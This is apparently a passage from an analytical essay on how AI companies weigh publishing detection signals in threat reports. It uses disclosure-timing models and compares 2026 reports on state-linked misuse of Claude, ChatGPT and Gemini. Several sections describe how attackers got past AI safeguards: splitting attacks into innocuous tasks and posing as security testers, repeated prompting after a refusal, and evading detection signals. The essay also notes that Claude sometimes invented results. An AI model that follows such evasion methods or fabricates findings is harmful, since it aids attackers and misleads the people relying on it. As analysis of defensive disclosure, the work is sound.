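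Some signals are safe to publish because they come from activity the operator needs. Guru and colleagues revealed little that would help hackers avoid detection when they reported that lateral movement, which means moving from one computer to the next, marks high-risk accounts. A hacker who has to reach other computers can't skip this step, but can do it without Claude.

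## When is a disclosure worth the loss of a signal?

A company that reveals a detection signal may lose it, so the company has to judge which cases justify the loss. In *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (1979), the political scientist Robert Axelrod treated a similar choice by governments as a mathematical problem. Using a resource such as a double agent or a broken code risks revealing it to the enemy, so a government has to decide whether to use it now or save it for something more important.

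During the Second World War, for example, Britain could read many German messages, but acting on them too openly might have led Germany to change its codes. Axelrod notes that the historians Michael Howard and David Kahn disputed one author's claim that Britain let German bombers destroy Coventry in 1940 to protect this secret.

Axelrod illustrated the choice with a dice game in which the player decides which roll to accept and waiting costs money. On average, a player wins $8.25 by waiting for a three or higher, wins $7 by accepting any roll, and loses $3 by holding out for a six. Axelrod showed that the best strategy in this kind of problem is to set a threshold and use the resource whenever the stakes reach it.

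### The model

*Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) adapts this idea to computer attacks. The attacker knows of a flaw in a target's computers and must decide when to exploit it. The target may notice the attack and fix the flaw, but it may also fix the flaw while the attacker waits.

In each period, say a year, the attacker sees how much is at stake and decides whether to act. The attacker knows how often large and small stakes occur, but not which will come next. The value of the resource is then:

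V = p(E + wSV) + (1 − p)wPV

- p is the chance that the stakes reach the attacker's threshold.
- E is the average stake when they do.
- w is the discount factor, which makes a gain next year worth less than the same gain now.
- S, which Axelrod and Iliev call stealth, is the chance that the resource still works next year if the attacker uses it now.
- P, or persistence, is the chance that it still works next year if the attacker doesn't use it.
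- V is the total value of the resource, including its future uses.

The attacker uses the resource this year with probability p. If the attacker uses it, the average gain is E, and the attacker still has the resource next year with probability S. If the attacker waits, there is no gain this year, and the attacker still has the resource next year with probability P.

The equation gives a rule for individual cases. When the stake is s, using the resource is worth s + wSV and waiting is worth wPV, so the attacker should act when s is at least w(P − S)V. Here P − S is how much using the resource raises the risk of losing it, and wV is what the resource would be worth next year.

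Axelrod and Iliev conclude that waiting to use a resource makes sense when using it would probably destroy it, when it would otherwise last, and when a few rare events matter far more than the rest. They think China ignored this in 2010, when it tried to make Japan release a fishing boat captain by stopping exports of rare earths, which electronics makers need. China controlled 97 percent of the world's rare earth exports, and Japan released him within three days. But Japan, the United States and others then invested in production outside China. China could probably have kept its power over them for years if it had waited for a more important dispute.

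### Applying it to threat reports

Axelrod and Iliev wrote about attackers and did not apply their model to threat reports. If we apply it to them, the resource is a detection signal, and a company uses it by publishing evidence that reveals it. The stakes are how much good that evidence would do in a particular case.

Suppose stakes of 1 to 6 are equally likely and w is 0.9. The signal is again a misspelled ministry name. The operator would probably correct the misspelling after reading about it (S = 0.2) but would otherwise probably keep it (P = 0.9).

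If the company publishes only at stakes of 4 or more, it publishes half the time (p = 0.5), and the average stake of the cases it publishes is 5 (E = 5). The equation is then V = 2.5 + 0.495V, so V is about 4.95. A threshold of 3 gives 4.92 and a threshold of 5 gives 4.58, so 4 is the best choice. The rule for individual cases gives the same threshold, because w(P − S)V is about 3.1, so a stake of 3 is too low to publish and a stake of 4 is high enough.

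| Signal | S | P | When to publish | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A misspelled name | 0.2 | 0.9 | At stakes of 4 or more | 4.95 |
| A task the operator can't avoid | 0.85 | 0.9 | Always | 14.9 |
| A server address the operator will soon replace | 0.2 | 0.4 | Always | 4.27 |

The company should always publish the task because the signal will probably survive. It should also always publish the address, even though publication will probably make it useless, because the address would probably have expired anyway. Many of the indicators that security companies publish also seem likely to expire whether or not they are published.

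If the company always published the misspelling, V would be 4.27, so choosing the right cases adds only about 16 percent. Choosing well matters more when a few cases are far more important than the others. Axelrod and Iliev also consider stakes that double at each step, from 1 to 32. The company should then publish the misspelling only when the stakes are 16 or 32. That gives a V of 20, compared with about 12.8 if it always publishes.

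The discount factor also depends on how often a suitable case comes up. Axelrod pointed out that if a resource is at risk every year, even in years without an important event, a government loses more by waiting when such events are rare. In the original example with stakes of 1 to 6, if a shortage of suitable cases lowered w from 0.9 to 0.5, the company should reveal the misspelling at any stake of 2 or more.

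### What if the estimates are wrong?

These numbers are invented, and a company would struggle to find real ones. A University of Kent blog post objected that the 2014 model requires people to guess probabilities and measure things that can't be measured, such as the effect of an attack. Axelrod and Iliev offer some benchmarks for software flaws. For example, researchers independently rediscovered only about 3 to 5 percent of the flaws found in two web browsers over three years, so an unused flaw can last a long time. Comparable figures for AI companies' detection signals don't seem to exist.

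A company can still use the model to calculate how much it would lose by misjudging S. Suppose it thinks S is 0.85 when it is really 0.2. It will publish every case and get 4.27 instead of 4.95, a loss of 14 percent. If it makes the opposite mistake, it will publish only half its cases and get 11.8 instead of 14.9, a loss of 21 percent. Too much secrecy is therefore the worse mistake in this example, but with the doubling stakes, too much openness is slightly worse, with a loss of 18 percent against 14.

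A company may also overestimate P, because a state could learn about a signal by breaking into the company. In December 2026, EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* said that security reviews had placed both companies at or just below level three on a five-level scale. A signal may therefore be easiest to steal for the operators it is most important to hide it from.

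### What the model leaves out

In Axelrod and Iliev's model, the attacker gains nothing from an unused resource, but a company can keep finding accounts with a detection signal while it stays secret. Suppose the accounts found through the misspelling are worth 1 a year to the company, on top of anything it gains by publishing. V then rises to about 7.1, and the company should publish only at stakes of 5 or 6. The original model leaves out this yearly benefit, so it overstates the value of publishing a productive signal.

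The model also leaves out what the ban itself reveals to the operator. P should be the chance that the signal still works after the ban if the company publishes no report. If the ban alone would lead the operator to check its documents and correct the spelling, P might be 0.4 instead of 0.9, and the company should then publish every time. But a report also warns everyone else with the same habit, so this argument for publishing is strongest when the signal is unique to one operator.

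Another difficulty is that the stake depends on how much more a report achieves with the revealing detail than without it, not on how serious the case is. A company might uncover an assassination plot and still have little reason to reveal the signal if public evidence already persuades most readers. The detail may also fail to persuade sceptics, as happened when FBI Director Comey disclosed one about the Sony hackers.

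Disclosing evidence can also help a company later, because readers who have checked several of its accusations and found them sound may believe one that it can't support publicly. Axelrod's model leaves out this benefit because he assumed that the stakes don't depend on whether the government uses its resource.

### When does disclosure help defenders more than attackers?

Axelrod and Iliev consider only the gains of whoever holds the resource, but a threat report can also help people outside the company. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), Peter Swire asked when publishing information helps defenders more than attackers. Swire, a law professor who had been the Clinton administration's chief counselor for privacy, wanted to reconcile a common saying among programmers, that there is "no security through obscurity", with the military saying that "loose lips sink ships".

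Swire sorted disclosures by how much they help each side. The examples in the table are applications to threat reports, not Swire's own.

| Swire's category | Help to attackers | Help to defenders | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open source | Low | High | A technique that hackers can't easily give up |
| Information sharing | High | High | The address of a server that hackers are still using |
| Military | High | Low | The score at which a classifier flags an account |
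| Public domain | Low | Low | Text that an operator has already posted on a public website |

Publishing is most attractive in the open-source category and least attractive in the military one. In the information-sharing category, it may be best to tell only the defenders. Swire thought openness was more useful when many outsiders need protection and the defender can't reach only the friendly ones. An AI company can privately contact the few other companies that run large models, but not everyone who might receive a phishing email. Governments have a similar option. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) argues that a state afraid of exposing its sources can give intelligence about a violation to an international organisation equipped to keep it secret.

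The table also shows a gap in Swire's account. Text on a public website may help neither attackers nor defenders, but it can be the best evidence for a reader who wants to check an accusation.

*Is this Paper Dangerous?* (Shapiro and Siegel, 2010) argues that a government should release information about how terrorist groups operate whenever society can make better use of it than the terrorists can. US officials declassified many documents captured in Afghanistan, Iraq and elsewhere, and researchers used them to identify weaknesses in covert organisations. By the same reasoning, a company has a good case for publishing an operator's internal plans, which many outsiders can study, but a weaker one for publishing a payment pattern that only it and a few other companies could search for.

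*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* found that full disclosure of software flaws made attacks start earlier and reach more targets, but did not change their total number. An account of the research published by LSE adds that attacks ended sooner, which suggests that disclosure sped up countermeasures. This result doesn't transfer easily to detection signals, because publishing a flaw helps defenders fix it, while publishing a signal helps the operator fix whatever gave the operation away.

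### The pit and the camera

*What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), an earlier draft of the theory, explains why surveillance is a special case. A pit covered with leaves may catch the first intruder, but others will see the hole and walk around it. A hidden camera can record one break-in after another without anyone noticing. So secrecy adds little to defences that attackers can test repeatedly, such as firewalls, but a lot to surveillance. But if the defender publishes a photograph from the camera, intruders may be able to work out the camera's location from the angle.

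AI companies use both visible and hidden defences. Users can see when a classifier blocks a request and can try different wording, but they get no sign when a program flags their account for review. A company therefore gives away less by describing what it blocks than by describing what it silently flags.

Swire's critics doubted that attackers could often be kept ignorant. On a security mailing list, Aitel (2004, *Security & Obscurity*) objected that an attacker can run a program as many times as necessary. Swire replied that this isn't true when the program runs on someone else's system and the attacker can't get continuous access. Claude and ChatGPT run on their makers' systems, but an operator with a supply of new accounts can keep testing them.

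Shostack (2004), in *Swire on Disclosure*, argued that defenders find it hard to estimate how much attackers learn from each attempt, and make bad decisions if they guess too low. Swire agreed that this is often hard to estimate, but called surveillance the one clear case for secrecy. An AI company can't rely entirely on that case, because it bans the accounts it finds, which alerts their users.

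### How an AI company's choice differs from an agency's

AI companies have no equivalent of an intelligence agency's legal duty to protect its sources and methods, so they can reveal a detection signal without justifying an exception. Anthropic says it publishes because it has "a responsibility to disclose malicious misuse of our services". But it set this responsibility for itself, and a company can disclose misuse without disclosing much evidence.

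A company can also stop the misuse of its own model by cutting off the operator's access, without telling anyone. It therefore often has less reason to publish than an agency, which may have no way to stop a planned attack except to warn people. But a banned operator can move to another company's model, so warning other companies can still be valuable.

Companies have another advantage when they can retrain their detectors, since an agency can't retrain an informant who has been arrested. Green and Long argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* that states are more willing to reveal a secret military capability if they can duplicate it and if the adversary may be unable to counter it. Suppose that a classifier has the same S and P as the misspelled name, but the company can rebuild it half the times it stops working. The chance of having a working classifier next year is then 0.6 if the company publishes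 and 0.95 if it doesn't. The company should therefore publish when the stakes are 3 or more, instead of 4 or more.

Intelligence agencies can sometimes protect a source with a cover story. During the First World War, Britain decoded the Zimmermann telegram, in which Germany offered Mexico an alliance against the United States. According to Swire's 2001 draft, British intelligence made the leak appear to come from inside the Mexican government, so the telegram became public while Britain kept reading German messages. An AI company can't safely do the same, because inventing a source for its evidence would deceive the readers it is trying to convince.

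Commercial interests complicate a company's estimate of the stakes. *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* (Swire, 2006) separates the security reasons for disclosure from the competitive ones. A company may keep a detector secret because rivals could copy it, or publish a case because it makes the company look vigilant. OpenAI's June 2026 report described a campaign, probably from China, that used ChatGPT to write comments and create images blaming AI data centres for higher electricity prices. OpenAI depends on such data centres, so it had a direct interest in the subject. It called the debate about AI policy legitimate, but readers can't tell whether it would have been as eager to expose a campaign in favour of data centres. Evidence that outsiders can check is worth more in a case like this, because they have an obvious reason to doubt the company.

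Privacy can be a reason to withhold evidence even when the company would lose no signal by publishing it. A company's best evidence is often its customers' conversations and payment records. If the account belongs to a reseller, these may include conversations of people who have nothing to do with the operation. An agency also has to protect bystanders, but it has not promised its targets confidentiality, as a company has promised its customers. When a company cites privacy, outsiders may find it hard to tell whether it is protecting its customers or hiding a weak case.

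Congressional intelligence committees can examine an agency's secret evidence, but no comparable body routinely checks AI companies' threat reports against the underlying records. Governments have still kept too much secret despite this oversight. Swire argued in 2001 that agencies have strong incentives to do so because they don't face a market test. When Shapiro and Siegel surveyed 186 US homeland security officials from government and industry, 67 percent said that the use of "sensitive but unclassified" labels had increased since 2000, and five said that it had decreased.

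Customers choose an AI model mainly for what it can do and what it costs. A vague threat report is unlikely to make them leave, and they can't see the evidence that the company left out. A company that overestimates the value of its signals can therefore keep withholding too much without losing business.

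## What do the companies' reports reveal, and what do they hold back?

Outsiders can compare what several companies published about similar cases, though they can't see what each company left out. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all described state-linked hackers or propagandists who had used AI. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote about customers of their own models, while Google combined what it saw on Gemini with Mandiant's investigations of break-ins. Microsoft wrote *CaptiveCrunch* (2026), on attacks through hotel Wi-Fi, as a defender of its customers' computers and accounts.

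The table lists eight cases. Anthropic labels each operator it tracks with a number beginning with GTG, for "generative threat group".

| Case | How the company found it | Evidence for who was behind it | Wording | What others can search for | Held back or shared privately |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: GTG-20006, Russian espionage | Not stated | Language, methods and targets | "consistent with public reporting" | Indicators, malware names | Date of discovery; shared intelligence with authorities and partners "where appropriate" |
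| Anthropic: GTG-04001, Russian propaganda in Africa | Tip from outside researchers | The researchers' findings; documents written with Claude | "We assess", with no grade | Media outlets and platforms | The "behavioral signatures" it now looks for |
| Anthropic: GTG-34001, Iranian propaganda | "Internal investigations" | Users' own statements, branded documents, public sources, account data | "State-aligned", with no grade | Institutions, project codes, channels | Officials' names; shared indicators with partners |
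| OpenAI: Chinese law-enforcement user | Not stated | Status reports that matched public posts | "linked to an individual associated with" law enforcement | Hashtags, a website | The user's name and province |
| OpenAI: campaign against data centres | Not stated | Language, VPNs, an uploaded work report | "likely" | Hashtags, screenshots of posts | No name given for the company behind it |
| OpenAI: campaign on tariffs | Not stated | Vocabulary typical of Chinese police | "could not establish" the exact affiliation | Screenshots of posts | Nothing stated |
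| Google Threat Intelligence Group: state-linked users of Gemini | General sources only | Names of groups it already tracked | "associated with", "suspected" | Names of tools and malware | In a criminal case, the name of the flawed software |
| Microsoft: hotel Wi-Fi attacks | "has observed" | Overlaps with earlier operations | "assesses", with no grade | 12 indicators, ready-made searches | Names of the venues and countries |

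### One Russian operation, two reports

GTG-20006 is the Russian-speaking operation that hijacked hotel Wi-Fi. Anthropic identified more than 20 targeted organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The hackers copied whole mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components and spent several days taking apart the software of a stolen drone vision system. Anthropic published one operator's handle, "JackPoterz", and a list of indicators. Critics had faulted its November 2025 espionage report for not including indicators.

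Anthropic was more cautious about who the hackers worked for. It described its attribution as "consistent with public reporting" that linked them to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for APT29, one of the groups that hacked the Democratic National Committee. Readers can't tell from this wording whether Anthropic had its own evidence of the link or was deferring to other investigators.

Microsoft's report, published six weeks earlier on July 31, explained why it attributed the campaign to Midnight Blizzard. It acknowledged that the campaign resembled one by Forest Blizzard, a different group that had also redirected victims' internet traffic. Microsoft based its attribution partly on the hackers' choice of victims and how they stole email, which were both similar to Midnight Blizzard's. The hackers also used device code phishing, as Midnight Blizzard had since August 2024. In this technique,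 an attacker starts a login and tricks the victim into approving it by typing a code into a genuine Microsoft page. Microsoft cited the US and British governments for the link between Midnight Blizzard and Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR.

An outsider can partly check that the two companies were describing the same hackers. Anthropic's list of malware includes "CloudSyncSvc", and Microsoft found a program that installed itself on victims' computers as "Cloud Sync Service". But the two reports aren't independent, since Microsoft thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for helping with its investigation.

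Each company saw a different part of the attack. In July, Microsoft was still investigating how the hackers had got into the hotel networks. In September, Anthropic reported that the hackers had broken into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi and used stolen administrator credentials to redirect the traffic. Anthropic presumably knew this because the hackers had used Claude for some of the work.

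Microsoft published four domains, six IP addresses and two file hashes. Nine of these 12 indicators had first appeared that July, so they were much more recent than the addresses in the 2025 study of domain names, which hackers had typically stopped using months before anyone published them. Defenders could block the servers during the attacks, but the hackers also learned which servers to replace. Microsoft also listed the date it first saw each indicator, so the hackers could work out how long each had gone unnoticed.

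The ready-made searches may stay useful for longer. One looks for programs or archives that appear on a computer within two minutes of a Wi-Fi connection test. This search is harder for the hackers to avoid than changing a server, because their attack depends on reaching travellers as they connect. Microsoft warned that the search will also find harmless files.

Neither company explained how it first noticed the hackers, and Anthropic gave no date for the discovery or the ban. Readers therefore can't tell whether Anthropic caught the hackers itself or heard about them from Microsoft, which matters for judging how well Anthropic's detection works.

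### A tip from outside researchers

GTG-04001 was a Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, who used Claude to produce daily material for a local radio station. Anthropic did explain that this case began with a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary organisation Wagner. The project had reported that Wagner created the station in 2017 and paid for it.

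Anthropic added what it could see in the account. The user had Claude write employment contracts that demanded loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent". The user also scored the staff's articles, asked Claude whom to keep and whom to fire, and forged government documents. When the user asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them, Claude refused.

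Anthropic concluded that the Russian state directed the operation. It identified the user as the local coordinator for Politology, a Wagner influence organisation that reportedly came under SVR control in late 2023. All Eyes on Wagner confirmed the identities of the people involved, but it had also sent the tip, so Anthropic had only one outside source. The contracts show whom the staff had to support, but not who employed the user. Anthropic published little of the evidence that tied the user to Politology.

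Crediting the tip had almost no downside for Anthropic, because All Eyes on Wagner publishes its own investigations. A company would have to be more careful with a tip from someone who worked at the radio station.

### Users who named their employers

GTG-34001 covers the three Iranian propaganda campaigns whose users had told Claude where they worked. Anthropic traced one account to an organisation under Iran's culture ministry, one to a propaganda office that operated from a seminary in Mashhad, and one to the Bina Cultural Observatory. Some documents had official branding in their footers. Public sources confirmed the roles of several people, and channels sympathetic to Iran's Revolutionary Guards distributed some of the material.

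Users can lie to a chatbot about who employs them, and a contractor may use a client's letterhead. Anthropic allowed for this by writing that each user worked "within or on behalf of" an institution. The work included plans for the Supreme Leader's funeral and a nine-part programme of influence abroad. A hoax is unlikely, because the users had no obvious reason to fake this work in conversations they probably thought were private.

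By publishing this evidence, Anthropic effectively warned other operators not to name their employers. They could easily leave the ministry's name blank and fill it in later. That would make the next operation harder to attribute, but not necessarily harder to detect, because the user would still be asking for fake personas and propaganda plans.

Anthropic was less open about its own records. It linked one account to a director at the Bina observatory partly through "account telemetry", but did not specify what data it used. The term could cover anything from login times to connection addresses.

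### Status reports from a police user

In February 2026, OpenAI also relied mainly on what a user had typed. The user, who was associated with Chinese law enforcement, had asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, and OpenAI searched the internet for the activities those reports described.

One report listed hashtags, including a Japanese phrase meaning "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI found this hashtag on posts attacking Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, from late October 2025, about when the user submitted the report. Hardly anyone had seen the posts. The most popular meme on Pixiv, a Japanese site for artists, had 108 views, and none of the YouTube videos had more than four. Someone outside the campaign would have been unlikely to know about the hashtag, so its presence in the report is strong evidence that the user had inside knowledge.

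Another match is weaker because the user could have learned about the incident from the news. The user described a fake obituary that operators had spread about the dissident Jie Lijian, and OpenAI found an account that had posted one in August 2023. Voice of America's Chinese service had reported on the fake death notices that October.

OpenAI could point to a website to connect the campaign to the police. The user mentioned a "pro-Japan exhibition hall", a site that published personal information about dissidents. The same words formed the logo of a site that OpenAI had linked in 2024 to Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese influence operation. Meta had attributed Spamouflage to people associated with Chinese law enforcement in 2023. Anyone can compare the wording, but the link to the police depends on Meta's evidence and on whatever else OpenAI knew about the user.

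The scale of the effort is harder to establish. OpenAI concluded that it involved "at least hundreds of staff", largely because the user's status reports mentioned 300 operators in one province and similar teams in others. But people who write such reports for their superiors have a reason to exaggerate. The OpenAI investigator Ben Nimmo nevertheless called the effort "industrialized" in Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says*.

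Axios also asked whether operators would change their tactics now that OpenAI had published what gave them away. The easiest change would be to stop editing status reports in ChatGPT. The user's reports described police teams that already ran Chinese models locally, so they could easily do the editing there, and OpenAI would lose its best source on them. Publication also warned teams in other provinces, not just the user OpenAI had already banned.

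### When the company knows less

OpenAI had less evidence in June 2026, when it reported on two other Chinese campaigns. It judged that the campaign against data centres was "likely" the work of a social media team at a private technology company with provincial government clients. The users wrote in Simplified Chinese, connected through VPNs and uploaded a report on how to build accounts that social media platforms wouldn't detect. OpenAI did not name the company or explain how it knew about the clients.

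The users in the other campaign criticised US tariffs and technology policy. They also asked for risk assessments of protests, petitions and incidents involving the police. One called their accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform with comments. OpenAI considered the vocabulary consistent with China's public security system but wrote that it "could not establish the operators' precise institutional affiliation".

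This wording helps readers separate what OpenAI didn't know from what it chose not to publish. OpenAI didn't make this distinction for the private technology company, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI knew the company's name.

### Does the pattern hold?

These cases suggest that companies readily publish what users typed and details that anyone can match against public material, but reveal little about what started an investigation. In the influence operations section of its September report, Anthropic wrote that "[e]ach case explains how we found the activity". In two of the nine cases, the explanation is a tip from a named organisation, either All Eyes on Wagner or OpenAI. In the other seven, it is a phrase such as "internal detections" or "ongoing investigations". Anthropic gave no explanation for its surveillance cases.

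OpenAI's reports are similar. In February, it said that a lead from Meta had exposed a user, probably Russian, whose articles appeared on African news sites under the name "Dr Manuel Godsin". It also described how it checked whether Godsin existed. The articles gave him a doctorate from the University of Bergen, but neither the university's library nor Norway's national research database had any record of him. His photograph also appeared on the profile of a law student in St Petersburg.

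OpenAI's account of the Burke Institute, the fake think tank, starts with "an investigation into AI-generated social media posts" but leaves out what prompted the investigation. Readers can still repeat one of OpenAI's checks. The company took 36 articles linked to experts on the institute's website and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere.

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that APT45, a North Korean group, had sent thousands of repetitive prompts about software flaws. It also quoted a prompt in which another group posed as a security expert. It did not explain how it linked these users to the groups. Google was much more open about a criminal exploit that it believed someone had written with a model other than Gemini. It had "high confidence" that AI had helped, because the code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. These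 clues were in the criminals' code, so explaining them revealed nothing about how Google monitors Gemini.

Companies do disclose what triggered detection when the operator could already see it. Anthropic revealed that a classifier had blocked the grant application on the mosquito-borne virus, but the operator would almost certainly have noticed the block.

Some of the indicators Anthropic published are a more surprising exception. Its indicators for a Chinese operation that compiled dossiers on religious leaders across Asia include "internal template signatures" and a "state-security lexicon". Another AI company could search its own traffic for these features, but the operators could also learn which ones to change. However, a government office may be unwilling to redesign its templates or give up its official vocabulary. For example, each dossier had a section on the target's "grab handles",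 a term Communist Party officials use for leverage over someone. If the office keeps using such terms, Anthropic loses little by publishing them.

Companies may also publish what users typed because that is most of what they have. Anthropic said it can watch an influence operation while someone is building it with Claude, but has to rely on public sources once the material leaves Claude. Companies may also leave out what triggered an investigation for reasons other than protecting their detection methods. The investigation may have begun with several weak clues, or so late that the company would rather not discuss it.

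### Accusing companies of copying Claude

Anthropic was far more willing to give names and numbers when it accused Chinese AI developers of covertly using Claude's answers to train their own models. It named seven companies and attributed the campaigns to them "with high confidence". For five of them, it reported how many exchanges with Claude it had observed.

| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
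|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | About 860,000 |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | About 20,000 |

The averages are Anthropic's totals divided by the length of each period, with May to July counted as 92 days. DeepSeek's total was about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high.

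Anthropic's counts of the traffic it linked to each company look precise, but only Anthropic can check them. To explain how it made the links, it mentioned only metadata and "signals of irregular activity". It also alleged that Alibaba had used the answers in three versions of its Qwen model. Anthropic may have good evidence for this, since it reported that Alibaba also used Claude to help develop its training systems, but it did not publish that evidence. It accused another of the seven companies, MiniMax, of running a reseller of American models through a shell company, but didn't name the shell company, so outsiders can't look up who owns it.

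Anthropic wrote that it had included only "a small sample" of the copying techniques. Leaving out the rest keeps effective techniques from other copiers, rather than hiding how Anthropic detects copying. It also does little harm to Anthropic's credibility, since readers mainly need to know who did the copying and how Anthropic can tell.

Anthropic did not claim that the Chinese government had ordered or paid for any of this. This part of the report mentions Chinese soldiers and police only as customers of the accused companies. Anthropic alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude. One request, from a user with probable links to the Chinese military, contained surveillance footage. Others came from engineers building a case management system for the police. These users thought they were using a Chinese model.

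US agencies made a similar accusation the same week. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) describes an advisory in which the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese AI companies of a "systematic" effort to copy American models. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that the advisory named six companies and that Beijing rejected its claims. The article includes no reply from the companies, and Beijing's general denial doesn't address Anthropic's figures for any one company. The advisory may not be independent support for Anthropic, because the agencies may have drawn on information from American AI companies.

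Google has described the same problem without naming anyone. TechNadu's *State-Backed Hackers Use Gemini AI for Cyberattacks Aimed at Cyber Espionage* quotes the Google Threat Intelligence Group's February 2026 report, which attributes frequent copying attempts to researchers and "private sector entities all over the world". No company can answer an accusation that vague, whereas DeepSeek could at least dispute a specific count for 14 days in July.

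### Do the companies gain from what they publish?

Anthropic accused its own competitors, and OpenAI exposed a campaign against data centres, which it needs, so readers may suspect both companies of publishing for commercial reasons. OpenAI partly addressed this suspicion in its June report. It acknowledged that the operators were exploiting real public concern about energy prices, and found "no evidence of meaningful breakout" beyond their own activity. It argued that the campaign still mattered because it revealed which narratives Chinese operators were testing. OpenAI compared the campaign with a Chinese network that in 2022 targeted Lynas, a rare earths company planning a plant in Texas, and then two North American competitors. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute and Mandiant had documented that network's activity.

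The comparison makes it plausible that Chinese operators target foreign companies in industries that Beijing considers strategic, and a company can reasonably report being targeted. But hardly anyone saw the posts about data centres, so a resident who opposes a local data centre could fairly complain that OpenAI had publicly linked the cause to Chinese propaganda over a campaign with so little effect.

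OpenAI was also defending its own reputation when it reported on a group of X accounts that claimed someone had compromised their ChatGPT data. It called the allegations "entirely false", but readers have to take that on trust. It linked these accounts to the tariff campaign because accounts from the two groups reposted or quoted the same material, once within a few hours of each other. Outsiders could have checked this on X, but X appears to have suspended many of the accounts, so readers now depend largely on OpenAI's screenshots.

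Anthropic's report includes material that makes the company look good, such as its account of Zhipu giving up on copying Fable's hacking abilities because of its safeguards. It also describes embarrassing failures. In one Chinese surveillance case, Claude refused a request but complied after further prompting, and in a related case it complied over many sessions without any safeguard intervening. These admissions make the report more believable, but readers still can't tell which cases Anthropic left out. Because Anthropic chose "the most notable and novel" cases, the report is a poor guide to who misuses Claude most.

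These interests matter less when outsiders can check the evidence. For example, the hashtag about Takaichi would be just as persuasive if an OpenAI competitor had found it.

### How closely can a company read its users' conversations?

The reports also reveal how much private material investigators can see. Anthropic reported that two members of a Chinese hacking group were undergraduates in Hunan. It named the security company where one of them had interned and another where the same student was interviewing for a job. OpenAI noticed that a scam worker in Cambodia had asked ChatGPT for tax advice and given their occupation as "scammer".

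Companies investigating hackers and scammers also see the conversations of people who did nothing wrong. When Anthropic examined the fraudulent dating apps, some of the exchanges it sampled came from users who had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress to what they thought was a person. The customers whose requests Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly passed on to Claude hadn't chosen to use it. Some of their requests contained working credentials for Chinese companies' systems and a Russian government database.

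Anthropic replies that some misuse, especially in biology, looks harmless in a single request, so companies need to retain some data and check who their users are. The platform behind the virus application hid its customers' requests by using a service that kept no record of them. The companies also limit what they publish. For example, OpenAI blacked out details in the scammers' documents it reproduced.

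This is a good argument for keeping and searching some data when the possible harm is as great as a pandemic. It is less convincing for the Kenyan campaign of fake grassroots posts, which by Anthropic's own assessment influenced no real people. Anthropic didn't report how many accounts its investigators read and cleared. Without that number, readers can't compare the harm Anthropic prevented with the intrusion on innocent customers.

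Keeping detection triggers secret stops operators from using them to avoid being caught. It also makes the intrusion on privacy harder to judge, because ordinary customers can't learn what might lead a stranger to read their conversations. Security testers and virologists have good reason to want to know, since their normal work resembles what investigators look for.

Spies, like other users who object to having their conversations read, can run a model on their own computers. In Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said that some operators had moved to open-source models after Anthropic's safeguards or bans caused them too much trouble. Publishing quotations from users' private files may encourage others to switch too. The most careful operators would probably leave first, and the companies would then learn mostly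 about the careless ones.

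## Did Anthropic withhold too much in its November 2025 espionage report?

On November 13, 2025, Anthropic accused a Chinese state-sponsored group of using Claude to spy on companies and governments. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group GTG-1002. The group tried to break into roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in "a handful" of cases. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, such as scanning networks, breaking in and sorting stolen data.

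The hackers had built software that divided an attack into small tasks and passed them to several copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Each task looked legitimate on its own. The hackers also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing code to exploit it and exploring the network behind it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the break-in. Claude sometimes invented results, such as credentials that didn't work, so the hackers had to check its findings.

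Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September. Over the next ten days it banned the accounts, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and contacted the authorities.

### What the report left out

Anthropic published no indicators of compromise. It described the hackers' tools only by type, such as password crackers, and named no victims. It attributed the campaign to China with "high confidence" in the accompanying blog post and stated the attribution as fact in the full report, but gave no grounds for it in either. Its only explanation of how it noticed the hackers was that "the sustained nature of the attack triggered detection".

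Anthropic disclosed more over the next five weeks. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, spoke to The Wall Street Journal for *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic's AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025) and to CyberScoop for *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. On December 17, Logan Graham, who runs the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous capabilities, testified under oath to two House subcommittees. The House Committee on Homeland Security published the transcript as *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026).

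| Question | Report and blog post, November 13 | Press interviews | Testimony, December 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How did Anthropic notice? | The attack's "sustained nature" | Nothing more | An automated system prompted a human investigation, within two weeks of the first confirmed attack |
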